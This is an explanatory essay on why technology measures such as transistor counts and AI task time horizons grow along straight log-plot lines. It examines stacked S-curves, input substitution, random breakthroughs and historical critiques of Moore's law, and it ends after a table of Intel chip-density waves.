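# Stacked S-curves and input substitution as an explanation of straight technology trend lines

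## What does a straight line on a log plot say, and why does it need explaining?

Some measures of technology grow by roughly the same percentage every year for decades. The best known is the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a computer's work) on a chip, which has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. This pattern is called Moore's law. A newer example is the length of the software tasks that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can complete, which has doubled in well under a year. The causes of this growth are less regular. A new way of printing circuits, for example, tends to bring small gains at first, then large ones, then hardly any. Growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling is called an S-curve.

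According to one explanation, the succession account, a total can grow steadily even though its causes do not, because new S-curves take over from old ones. An innovation or input that raises the total is called a driver. Input substitution is the replacement of a driver that is levelling off with one that still has room to grow.

### Log plots and doubling times

On a log plot, equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 10 million. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year climbs the same height every year, which makes a straight line. Its doubling time is also constant.

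Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, an average doubling time of 2.03 years. Those two counts are the only data in the table, and the values for the years between are calculated by assuming a constant growth rate.

| Year | Transistors per chip | Added in the previous ten years | Logarithm of the count (base 10) |
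|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2,308 | – | 3.36 |
| 1981 | 70,000 | 67,000 | 4.84 |
| 1991 | 2.1 million | 2.0 million | 6.32 |
| 2001 | 64 million | 62 million | 7.80 |
| 2011 | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 9.28 |
| 2021 | 58 billion | 56 billion | 10.76 |

The count grows about 30-fold every decade, which adds 1.48 to its base-10 logarithm. On an ordinary graph, the first forty years would look almost flat along the bottom.

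The growth rate of a quantity z at a given moment is its rate of change divided by its size, (dz/dt)/z. *Growth Accounting* (Border, 2017) explains that this equals the rate of change of ln z, the natural logarithm of z. The slope of the line on a log plot therefore gives the growth rate g, and the doubling time is (ln 2)/g, or about 0.69/g. For transistors, g is 0.34 a year, which compounds to about 41% annually.

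A straight line on a log plot means a constant growth rate, but it isn't evidence of what causes the growth. Data can also miss the trend by a fair amount and still look straight. A chip with half the transistors that the trend implies would sit 0.3 powers of ten below the line. The counts in the table span 7.4 powers of ten, so that gap is about 4% of the graph's height, and most readers would still call the plot straight.

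### The shape of a single S-curve

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, use it in this form for each wave of growth:

T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

T is the quantity at time t, K is its ceiling, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The constant r is the growth rate while T is far below K, and τ (tau) is the midpoint, the date when T reaches half of K.

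The growth rate of this curve is r(1 − T/K). At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate. Growth slows to half the initial rate at the midpoint and a tenth of it at 90% of the ceiling. On a log plot, the curve therefore climbs in a nearly straight line of slope r, then bends and goes flat, rather than forming an S.

The bend is short compared with a fifty-year trend. Burg and Ausubel give the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling as ln 81/r, where r is the initial growth rate. If the quantity initially doubles every two years, this takes a little under 13 years. The quantity grows ninefold in that time, whereas growth at the initial rate would have multiplied it by 81.

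Transistor counts rose about 25-million-fold between 1971 and 2021, to 58 billion. One S-curve could produce a line that long only if its ceiling were still far above the 2021 count. Early data cannot rule this out, because the left-hand part of a logistic curve looks the same whether the ceiling is near or far. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, has this problem with its own measurements. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when a logistic curve is fitted to the left side alone.

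### Moore's law, and why growth rates add

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He argued that putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper, until so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

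Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, found that the most complex chips had kept to the yearly doubling, and forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. People now use "Moore's law" to mean this 1975 version, applied to the number of transistors on a leading chip. (Our World in Data dates the two-year figure to 1965, a common mistake.) The straight line therefore has at least one bend. Burg and Ausubel fitted transistors per chip in two phases and got doubling times of 14 months and then 25 months. Mollick (2006) found it curious that a law revised after only ten years has a reputation as a stable yardstick for companies.

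Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, also shows how drivers combine. He split the growth in the number of components since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into factors that multiply. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, which together make about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly wasting less of the chip's surface.

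The factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Larger chips contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.7, for a total of 16 doublings in sixteen years. If y = a × b × c, then ln y = ln a + ln b + ln c, so the growth rate of y is the sum of the growth rates of a, b and c. The slope of an aggregate trend (the path of a measure that several causes move together) on a log plot is therefore the sum of its drivers' slopes.

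Moore thought that cleverness was nearly used up, with at most another factor of four to come, and saw no reason for the other two drivers to slow. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings in sixteen years remain, or one every 1.7 years, close to Moore's round figure of two years. (The Computer History Museum's *1965* page also mentions that Moore's newer data included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips.) Moore forecast a bend because one driver was levelling off and nothing was going to replace it. To keep the line straight, other drivers would have had to speed up by as much as cleverness slowed down.

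The same arithmetic lets researchers divide the growth in AI training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, among its drivers. The research group Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It also attributes about 40% of growth among the ten leading models to the use of more hardware.

### The time horizon of AI systems

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. It measures difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

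Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a second or so, like picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest took up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the team fitted this formula to its successes and failures:

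p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. This is the same curve as in the second-to-last formula, but here it relates one AI system's chance of success to task length rather than describing growth over time.

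The team then plots log h against each model's release date. A straight line fits well, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Transistor counts took about 24 years to grow that much. The pace may have picked up since 2024, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

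An hour of human work is a less precise unit than a transistor. METR (2026) gave error bars of about a factor of two in each direction for a single model's horizon, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one point, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together.

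Constant growth in AI time horizons need not mean constant growth in ability, because equal distances on the log axis can represent unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps and take up the same height on the log plot.

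### The puzzle

The pseudonymous orthonormal clearly stated the question of why such lines stay straight in *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in August 2011. A log plot of inflation-adjusted US economic output since the Civil War prompted the question. Output had stayed close to a line of about 3.5% growth a year. The Great Depression pushed it off the line, and World War II and the postwar recovery brought it back. Moore's law looked to orthonormal like another example.

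The puzzle for orthonormal was why growth kept a single pace, not why it was exponential. Over those 134 years the United States introduced an income tax, saw its car industry rise and fall, and went through the First World War and the Cold War. One would expect each of these to change the growth rate, and in different ways in different eras, so that the line had phases with different slopes. Yet apart from the Depression and the recovery, growth averaged over decades seemed to stay between 3 and 4%.

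The reply with the most votes was a warning not to collect only the examples that fit, but also to ask how many trends are *not* precisely exponential. Carl Shulman gave two examples from the preceding five years, when gains in the serial speed of computers (how fast they run one instruction after another) had abruptly fallen off and genomics had abruptly taken off. Another commenter, Pavitra, thought the trends that are almost straight mattered more than the clear exceptions. If there are many of them, the very straight trends may just be the end of a continuous range, but if there are few, the very straight trends look more like a separate group with its own cause.

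Another commenter, Mercurial, proposed that the growth feeds itself. Bacteria with plenty of food multiply in proportion to their number, and faster computers help engineers design the next generation of computers. Such growth does produce a straight line on a log plot. Pavitra's reply, probably the sharpest point in the thread, was that noise should accumulate in a self-feeding process.

In self-feeding growth, ln x rises each year by a constant g plus a random shock. Next year's growth starts from wherever x now stands, so nothing undoes the shock. If a bad year leaves x a quarter below its old line, x then grows at the old rate along a parallel line that is permanently a quarter lower. The shocks add up to a random walk, and if they are independent, the typical distance from the original line grows with the square root of the number of years. After the Depression, however, US output returned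 to roughly where it would have been anyway, which suggests that something besides self-feeding growth was pulling it towards a path.

That is only one recovery, though, and a world war fell in the middle of it. Peter Wildeford also objected that growth looks steady partly because the graph is zoomed out, and that a graph of the growth rate shows the economy fluctuating a good deal. orthonormal replied that ten-year averages remove the business cycle, and that he was confused by the lack of any longer drift.

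Several of the candidate answers could be true together. In the succession account, each driver levels off but another starts growing in time to keep the sum of their growth rates nearly constant. Burg and Ausubel see waves of this kind in the density of Intel's chips. Effort may also be rising, with firms putting in ever more money and people to get the same percentage gain. Or companies may treat the trend as a target and arrange their research to meet it, which would make Moore's forecast self-fulfilling, as the Computer History Museum describes it on its *2015* page. The straight line could also be a coincidence, with unrelated speedups and slowdowns happening to cancel. Finally, there may be a selection effect, in which the pattern results from people's choice of trends, measures or periods to study. For example, people name trends that stay straight but seldom name those that bend early.

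## How can parts that level off add up to a steady trend?

Drivers that level off can produce an almost perfectly straight line on a log plot. The succession account has to assume that new drivers keep coming and that the size of their gains stays in proportion to the time between them. If the drivers come at random, the line looks straight only when each gain is small.

### Adding curves with ever higher ceilings

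Suppose that several technologies contribute to one total and that each follows a logistic curve. Arnulf Gruebler found that canals, railways, motorways and airlines all spread in roughly this way, according to *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), which models the development of AI with several logistic curves. Let each new technology have a ceiling m times as high as the last one's, and let it reach its midpoint Δ (delta) years later. The total is then

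T(t) = Σ K mⁱ / (1 + e^(−r(t − iΔ)))

The index i numbers the technologies, and Σ means we add them up. K is the ceiling of technology 0, and r is the initial growth rate, which is the same for all of them.

Each technology follows the same curve as its predecessor, Δ years later and at m times the size. In a long series, the total therefore grows by a factor of m every Δ years, and its average slope on a log plot is ln(m)/Δ. If the ceilings rise fourfold every four years, the slope is 0.35 a year and the total doubles every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law.

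Ceilings that double every two years would give the same slope, and so would ceilings that rise eightfold every six years, because the larger rise makes up for the longer interval. But nothing in the formula requires rises and intervals to match in this way, so the constant growth rate is an assumption. If the ceilings rose fourfold, then threefold, then twofold, at equal intervals, the line would bend. *Forecasting* (2020) cites work by Modis in which a large S-curve breaks down into a cascade of smaller ones. A succession of S-curves can therefore produce a total that levels off just as easily as one that keeps growing. It explains how growth can continue after any one driver levels off, but not why the pace would stay constant.

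### How flat are the gaps between drivers?

For a quick estimate, suppose that each technology grows at rate r until it hits its ceiling and then stops dead. Climbing from one ceiling to the next takes ln(m)/r years, which leaves a flat stretch of

Δ − ln(m)/r

With fourfold leaps every four years and r = 1, each climb takes 1.4 years and the total is flat for the other 2.6. With r = 0.5, the climb takes 2.8 years and the flat stretch shrinks to 1.2. The flat stretch disappears when r falls to 0.35, the average slope of the whole trend. A slower driver would not finish its climb before the next one was due, so each driver must at first grow faster than the trend it supports.

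Logistic curves have no such sharp corner. At r = 1, a curve takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is longer than the four-year wait, so the next technology is well on its way up while the last one is still finishing. The table compares the quick estimate with the exact growth of logistic curves, again for fourfold leaps every four years. Average growth is 0.5 doublings a year in every case.

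| Initial growth rate r | Flat years in every four, if growth stops dead | Doublings a year, all curves added up | Doublings a year, highest curve only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.50 throughout | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.08 to 1.10 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.03 to 1.44 | 0.00 to 3.25 |

At r = 1 the total never goes flat, and its growth rate stays within about 12% of the average. At r = 0.5 the total is indistinguishable from a true exponential. Flat stretches appear only when each technology rises in much less time than the next one takes to arrive. At r = 3, the growth rate is less than half its average for nearly two years in every four. The plateau formula therefore overstates how much totals made of gradual, overlapping curves flatten.

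Many technology measures, such as the number of transistors on a leading chip or the highest speed of any aircraft, track the best performer rather than a total. These records grow less steadily than totals, because a technology that is still behind the leader adds nothing to the record and so cannot offset the leader's slowdown. At r = 1, the record grows by 1.1 doublings a year just after a new technology takes the lead, but by only 0.08 doublings a year by the time the next one overtakes it.

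Particle accelerators, the machines that physicists use to smash particles together, are the textbook case. Since 1930 each type of accelerator had raised the record energy exponentially until it reached a ceiling and a new type took over, according to *Big and Small* (2010). The curve over the top of them all was itself exponential and rose by a factor of 10 billion in 60 years, a doubling every 1.8 years. (The pace depends on the measure. *Accelerator Science and Technology Breakthroughs, Achievements and Lessons from the Tevatron* (2011) gives a growth rate about half as fast for 1930 to 1990. One possible reason is that when a fast beam hits a stationary target, the energy available for making new particles grows only as the square root of the beam's energy.)

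### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

So far we have assumed that new technologies arrive at regular intervals, but few people think invention works that way. Suppose instead that the chance of a breakthrough is the same at every moment, however long ago the last one came. This is called a Poisson process. For simplicity, suppose also that each breakthrough multiplies the measure immediately.

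The expected slope is the rate at which breakthroughs arrive times the average logarithm of their gains. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so one every four years averages half a doubling a year, or 20 doublings in 40 years. A hundred improvements of about 15%, or 0.2 doublings each, could produce the same average over those 40 years.

The total varies by chance much more with ten large breakthroughs than with a hundred small steps. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the number of arrivals is the square root of the expected number. For ten expected breakthroughs, this is 3.2 breakthroughs, or 6.3 doublings, since each is worth two doublings. For a hundred expected steps of 0.2 doublings each, it is 10 steps, or 2 doublings. In general, the standard deviation in doublings is √(Gs), where G is the expected number of doublings and s is the size of a step in doublings.

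One standard deviation either way would put the average doubling time between 1.5 and 2.9 years with the large breakthroughs, but between 1.8 and 2.2 years with the small steps. Long gaps between large breakthroughs are also a problem. If one arrives every four years on average, a given eight-year period has a 14% chance of having none.

Both histories look somewhat straighter in hindsight, when we can draw a line from the first point to the last. Halfway along, the data typically stray from that line by 3.2 doublings if the breakthroughs are large, and by 1 doubling if the steps are small. On a graph that spans 20 doublings, the larger gap is 16% of the height, which anyone would notice. The smaller gap is 5%, and most people would call that line straight.

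Large independent breakthroughs therefore make crooked lines. A straight line needs either many small steps or something that regulates the timing of the large ones. If the waits between fourfold breakthroughs varied by only a quarter of their average length, the standard deviation over 40 years would fall from 6.3 doublings to about 1.6. Planning research around a shared industry schedule might make the waits more regular in this way.

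### Are the steps small enough?

*Why is Moore's Law Exponential?* (Vepstas, 2003) argues that the trend comes from many small improvements that multiply. Each year the silicon is a little purer, the etching a little deeper, and the machine that prints the circuits a little sharper because its own motors and screws are better. Vepstas's explanation for why cars don't get exponentially faster is that engineers work just as hard on them, but the gains go into quieter cabins, lower fuel use, safety and better radios, whereas in processors nearly all of the gains went into speed.

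This explains why a trend is smooth better than it explains why its rate is constant. Small gains multiply into a straight line only if they keep coming at the same pace, and they may not. For example, operators of the Tevatron, a particle collider at Fermilab in the United States, raised its luminosity, which determines how many collisions it produces, in successive steps of a certain percentage each. *Accelerator Science and Technology Breakthroughs, Achievements and Lessons from the Tevatron* attributes the exponential growth to these regular steps. In colliders generally, such growth fades once the operators have tried every idea for improvement, and luminosity settles at its final level.

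In *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, Grossman and Helpman (1989) took the argument about small steps to its limit by modeling an economy with infinitely many products. Each product's quality rises in random jumps as firms race to invent the next version. But each product is a vanishingly small part of the economy, so by the law of large numbers the same fraction of products improves in every period, and total growth is constant. The growth rate equals the rate at which firms succeed times the logarithm of the improvement per success.

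The weak point is the assumption that products improve independently. Averaging removes luck that is specific to one product, but not the effect of an innovation that changes thousands of products together. In the model in *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm level* (Comin and Mulani, 2005), the variance of total productivity growth depends mainly on how often such general innovations arrive, while firms' own research mostly affects how much individual firms fluctuate. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998) models the largest innovations of this kind, such as the steam engine and electricity. In that model, growth slows or even turns negative while firms invest in the things that make each innovation useful, and picks up only afterwards. If a few technologies of this size drive a trend, we should not expect it to be smooth.

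Data on costs give a rough idea of how large the steps are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and modelled each one's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If the shocks come entirely from Poisson steps of equal size, we can work out that size. The average yearly change is the average number of steps per year times the step size, and the variance K² is the same number times the step size squared. Dividing the variance by the absolute value of the average change gives the step size, K²/|μ|.

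For the cost of a transistor, Farmer and Lafond estimate μ at −0.50 and K at 0.24. These values imply a step of 0.115 in natural logarithms, or 0.17 doublings. Each step would cut the cost by about 11%, and there would be a little over four steps a year. The same calculation gives 0.25 doublings for hard disks and 0.46 for DRAM, the main memory chips in computers. For DNA sequencing it gives 1.2, so a typical step would cut the cost by more than half.

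These figures depend on the assumption behind them. Price changes unrelated to innovation make the steps look larger than they are, and yearly averages blur sudden jumps. A low K doesn't prove that the steps were small, because large breakthroughs on a regular schedule would also keep K low. But it does rule out the possibility that the cost of transistors fell through a handful of large, independent breakthroughs.

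### What happens when the list of drivers is fixed?

A different way of combining S-curves is to multiply them, as Moore did with the drivers of transistor counts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a theorem about this case, as part of an argument that growth in AI time horizons may soon level off. They take k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints and multiply them:

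f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

The variable x is time, in units that make each curve's initial growth rate 1. The curves' midpoints are α apart, with α at least 2. σ is the logistic function, so every curve levels off at 1.

According to their Theorem 3.1, f grows roughly as e^(kx) until x = 0, goes through a phase of "squared exponential growth" and reaches a plateau after the last midpoint. To see why, we can add up the growth rates. Each curve's growth rate here is 1 − σ, so the slope of f on a log plot is

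[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket is close to 1 until its curve nears the midpoint, equals one half at the midpoint, and is close to 0 well after it. The slope therefore roughly equals the number of curves that have not yet levelled off. For four curves with midpoints at 4, 8, 12 and 16, the slope is 4.0 at x = 0, 3.0 at x = 6, 2.0 at x = 10, 1.0 at x = 14 and 0.1 at x = 18.

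The name of the middle phase is misleading, because a quantity that grows as e^(x²) speeds up. The formula that Ge and colleagues derive is

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

As x approaches the last midpoint, kα, the bracket shrinks to zero and, because of the minus sign, the exponent rises towards zero more and more slowly. On a log plot this is the left half of an upside-down parabola, whose slope, k − x/α, falls steadily. Growth continues throughout the phase, but at a declining percentage rate. Ge and colleagues describe this slowdown when they note that the base of the exponential decays.

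The decline is easy to miss when there are many drivers. If twenty curves are still growing, the loss of one takes only 5% off the growth rate, and a graph that covers just a few midpoints will look almost straight. But the slope is still falling, and it will reach zero unless someone adds new drivers.

Making the list longer doesn't work in this model, because a pure logistic factor contributes its full growth rate of 1 even when its midpoint is a century away and nobody has invented the technology yet. An endless list would therefore give an infinite slope. For AI data, Ge and colleagues use a more realistic factor, 1 + γh, to represent training models to reason step by step. Here h is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1, and γ (gamma) sets the size of the eventual gain. The factor equals 1 until the technology arrives, then rises to 1 + γ and stays there.

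Each driver of this kind adds a hump to the growth rate, which starts at zero, peaks and returns to zero. With γ = 3, the driver eventually multiplies the measure by four. If such a driver arrives every four years without end, the humps overlap and the average growth rate is half a doubling a year, the same as for the sum of curves with rising ceilings. The growth rates of the two models agree at every date, by an identity of Kronecker's in the theory of elliptic functions, so the table's column for added curves applies here as well. The steady trend depends more on new drivers continuing to arrive than on whether their effects are added or multiplied.

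### What a late driver does

If a fourfold improvement due in year 12 arrives in year 16, and every later driver builds on it, those drivers also arrive four years late. From then on the measure grows as fast as before, but along a parallel line at a quarter of the level it would have had. It returns to the old line only if something makes up the lost gain, such as two drivers arriving in one four-year interval or a single sixteenfold gain. But if the later drivers keep to their original dates, the gap closes once the late improvement is complete.

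If a driver never arrives, the effect depends on whether gains multiply or technologies add up. When gains multiply, missing a fourfold gain leaves the measure permanently at a quarter of its old path. When technologies add up, the next one's ceiling doesn't depend on the missing one, so the loss gradually disappears. The total is 19% below its old path once the next technology has levelled off, and 5% below once the one after that has.

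Real trends contain both kinds of driver. A jet engine does not need a better propeller, so a disappointing last generation of propellers would not have held jets back permanently. Finer lines on a chip, however, multiply the benefit of a larger chip. Ge and colleagues assume that the drivers of AI progress multiply because training in reasoning works only on a strong base model, but they say this assumption still needs a lot of testing.

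If no new driver takes over as the old ones level off, the trend line goes flat, however the drivers combine. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to build the next generation.

### What the residuals should look like

All of these models can produce a line that looks roughly straight on a log plot, but they leave different patterns in the residuals, which are the gaps between the data points and the straight line.

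Drivers that arrive at regular intervals produce a regular wave around the trend, with one cycle per driver. The wave is larger when each driver rises more abruptly. With fourfold increases every four years and r = 1, the sum of the curves varies by only about 5% from peak to trough, which would be hidden by the measurement error in most data. With r = 3, it varies by a factor of 1.8. Finding no waves is therefore weak evidence against succession, unless there is reason to think the individual drivers rose quickly.

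If the steps are random and independent, the residuals have no tendency to return to zero, as with shocks in self-feeding growth. Steps of 0.2 doublings would typically push the measure about 1 doubling off its expected path in ten years and 2 doublings in forty. If drivers arrive on a regular schedule, or each new technology has its own ceiling, the residuals should return towards zero after a delay. With a fixed list of drivers, the residuals form an arch, with points below the fitted line at both ends and above it in the middle.

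Farmer and Lafond's forecasts bear on whether a technology's cost returns to its trend line after a shock. From successive dates in the past, they forecast each technology's cost using only the data available then. A random walk, in which shocks accumulate, gave better forecasts on average than a model in which costs return to a fixed trend line after every shock, especially over short periods. They also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Most of their series have only 15 or 20 points, too few to show which model is right for any single technology, but together they suggest that a technology that falls behind its trend usually doesn't catch up.

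For the cost of transistors, independent yearly shocks of the estimated size would add up to about 2 doublings over the 38 years of data, while the cost halved about 27 times. A drift of that size is enough to make a forecast wrong by three years, but it would hardly show on a log plot.

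## Was Moore's law a series of S-curves?

Computers were getting faster and cheaper long before the first chip. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) traces this improvement through five "paradigms", or basic ways of building a computer: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. In this version of the succession account, each paradigm is one S-curve and Moore's law is the fifth. Others have looked for smaller S-curves within Moore's law.

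### A century of computers

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The points curved upwards on a log plot, so the best-known example of the succession account is not a steady trend. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001.

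The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the machines can be written as

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

C is calculations per second per $1,000. In 1900 it starts at one calculation every 28 hours, with a doubling time of 4.1 years, which shrinks to 1.2 years by 2000. Nothing in the formula represents the five paradigms. Kurzweil derives the growth from progress that builds on itself and the acceleration from rising spending on computing.

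If each paradigm had levelled off well before the next took over, the points would sag below the curve at each changeover. Kurzweil sees a cascade of S-curves in the charts of communications technology, but does not point to one in the chart of computing. A sag would be hard to spot with about ten machines per paradigm, so the chart is compatible with a succession of S-curves but is not a test of it.

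Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether such trends predict anything or whether people are connecting milestones they picked arbitrarily. The choice of machines could well have smoothed Kurzweil's curve, but it could hardly have created growth of 14 powers of ten.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* accepts the series of S-curves but expects their total to follow an S-curve too. It estimates that when the total starts to fall behind an exponential, it can grow only by about another factor of ten. That fits the logistic formula, in which a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling has lost only a tenth of its initial growth rate. But that point is hard to identify from the data. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, yet the transistor count for 2021 was still in line with a doubling every two years.

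### Chips, computers and buyers

More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster or make people buy it. Computing power in use can grow exponentially only if chips and whole computers keep improving and the number of buyers keeps growing.

Chips have an advantage over most machines because they consist largely of one part repeated many times. If engineers shrink that part's length and width to 71% of their old size, twice as many fit in the same area.

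At the level of the whole computer, memory, wiring, cooling and software can each hold back a faster chip. Amdahl's law describes one such bottleneck. If a fraction p of a program has to run one step after another, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

When p is 10%, even a million processors cannot make the program ten times as fast. Programmers partly got around this limit by giving the processors more data to work on at once, which lets the parallel part of the job grow with the machine.

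Chip buyers pay for the next generation of factories, whose cost has doubled roughly every four years. The number of people using a product tends to follow an S-curve, so chip makers need new products and new customers as well as new transistors. Firms therefore try to move to a new technology while the old one is still growing.

This means growth can come from more sources, but it also makes steady growth harder to explain, because a late improvement in memory or a weak market can slow overall growth even when the chips arrive on time.

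### Which chips count, and in which year?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi argued that there was no steady trend to explain, partly because the definition of the law kept changing. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was counting those on the most complex chips. In a 1979 paper Moore called the same curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Others later applied the law to processing power and to prices, usually with a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore denied giving.

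The date assigned to a chip is also a matter of choice. Intel was selling a 16-kilobit memory chip in 1976, but Tuomi would date such chips to around 1983, based on the number shipped. At a doubling every two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11. Someone who dates some chips by their launch and others by their peak sales could make a very crooked line look straight. Using the same rule for every chip avoids most of this problem, because a constant delay shifts the whole line sideways without changing its slope.

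Tuomi doubts the component count of the chip that seemed to confirm Moore's first forecast. Moore's last data point in 1975 was a 16,384-bit memory chip, plotted at about 32,000 components, but his calculation used 64,000. With 32,000, the factor of 100 that Moore credited to "cleverness" would fall to 50. Tuomi also quotes the historian Robert Schaller, who wrote that the chip did contain almost 65,000 components.

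Tuomi found that the transistor count of Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. By 1997 the Pentium II had only about 40% of the transistors it would have had if the count had doubled every two years since 1971. A version of Intel's Celeron released in 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. Another released a couple of months later had 19 million, because Intel had moved cache, a fast memory that used to sit on separate chips, onto the processor.

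Tuomi treats the cache as a distortion, since memory packs transistors more densely than the rest of a processor. For transistor counts, though, it is a clear case of input substitution, because growth in the processor's own circuitry had slowed and memory took over as the source of growth. By 2000 the Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, which makes the average doubling time since 1971 about 24.5 months. The doubling time was not constant in Tuomi's figures, but the long-run average is almost exactly the one Moore gave in 1975.

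Part of Tuomi's case about prices depends on an arithmetic error. In one set of estimates, quality-adjusted desktop computer prices fell 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts this into a halving every 24 months, which is slower than the popular 18-month rule, but a price that falls 41% a year halves in about 16 months. Another estimate for nearly the same years was a fall of 17% a year, or a halving about every 45 months. Price estimates vary too much by method to show whether the trend was steady.

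Tuomi describes a succession of markets rather than technologies. In the late 1960s, the industry could not find enough uses for complex circuits, and calculators and memory chips rescued it. The IBM PC and Microsoft's software rescued it again in the mid-1980s, as did the internet in the mid-1990s. On this view, a pause in the growth of chips may mean only that customers have stopped buying, rather than that a technology has reached its limit.

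### Six waves in the density of Intel's chips

Burg and Ausubel looked for S-curves in Moore's law by taking the densest chip from Fairchild or Intel in each year from 1959 to 2013. They chose these companies because the two have the longest public record, and ended the series when Intel stopped publishing the figures they needed.

They measured transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip, because chips had also been getting larger. The area of a leading processor doubled every 8.3 years, or 0.12 times a year. In the later of their two phases, transistor counts doubled every 25 months, or 0.48 times a year. Subtracting the area rate from the transistor rate leaves 0.36 doublings a year for density, or one every 33 months.

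Burg and Ausubel first fitted transistor density directly with two straight lines on a log plot. In this fit, density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. But successive chips tended to fall on the same side of the line, and every chip since 1999 lay above it. Burg and Ausubel then tried a sum of two logistic curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and a sum of six.

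They compared the models by AICc, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The straight lines scored −26, the two curves −40 and the six curves −46. By the usual reading, the two curves are favoured over the straight lines by about 1,000 to 1, and the six curves over the two by about 20 to 1, provided the errors meet the score's assumptions.

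The table gives the six waves, with dates and densities worked out from the published parameters.

| Wave | Rise from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of previous ceiling | Associated technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1963–1969 | 18 | – | Flat (planar) silicon transistors, 1959 |
| B | 1969–1975 | 350 | 19 | MOSFETs, the type of transistor in all later chips, 1964 |
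| C | 1976–1984 | 2,800 | 8 | Transistors with silicon gates, 1971 |
| D | 1988–1994 | 31,000 | 11 | HMOS, a denser version used in the 8086 processor, 1978 |
| E | 1997–2001 | 680,000 | 22 | The 80486 processor, 1989 |
| F | 2003–2013 | 8.9 million | 13 | Printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers, 1990s |

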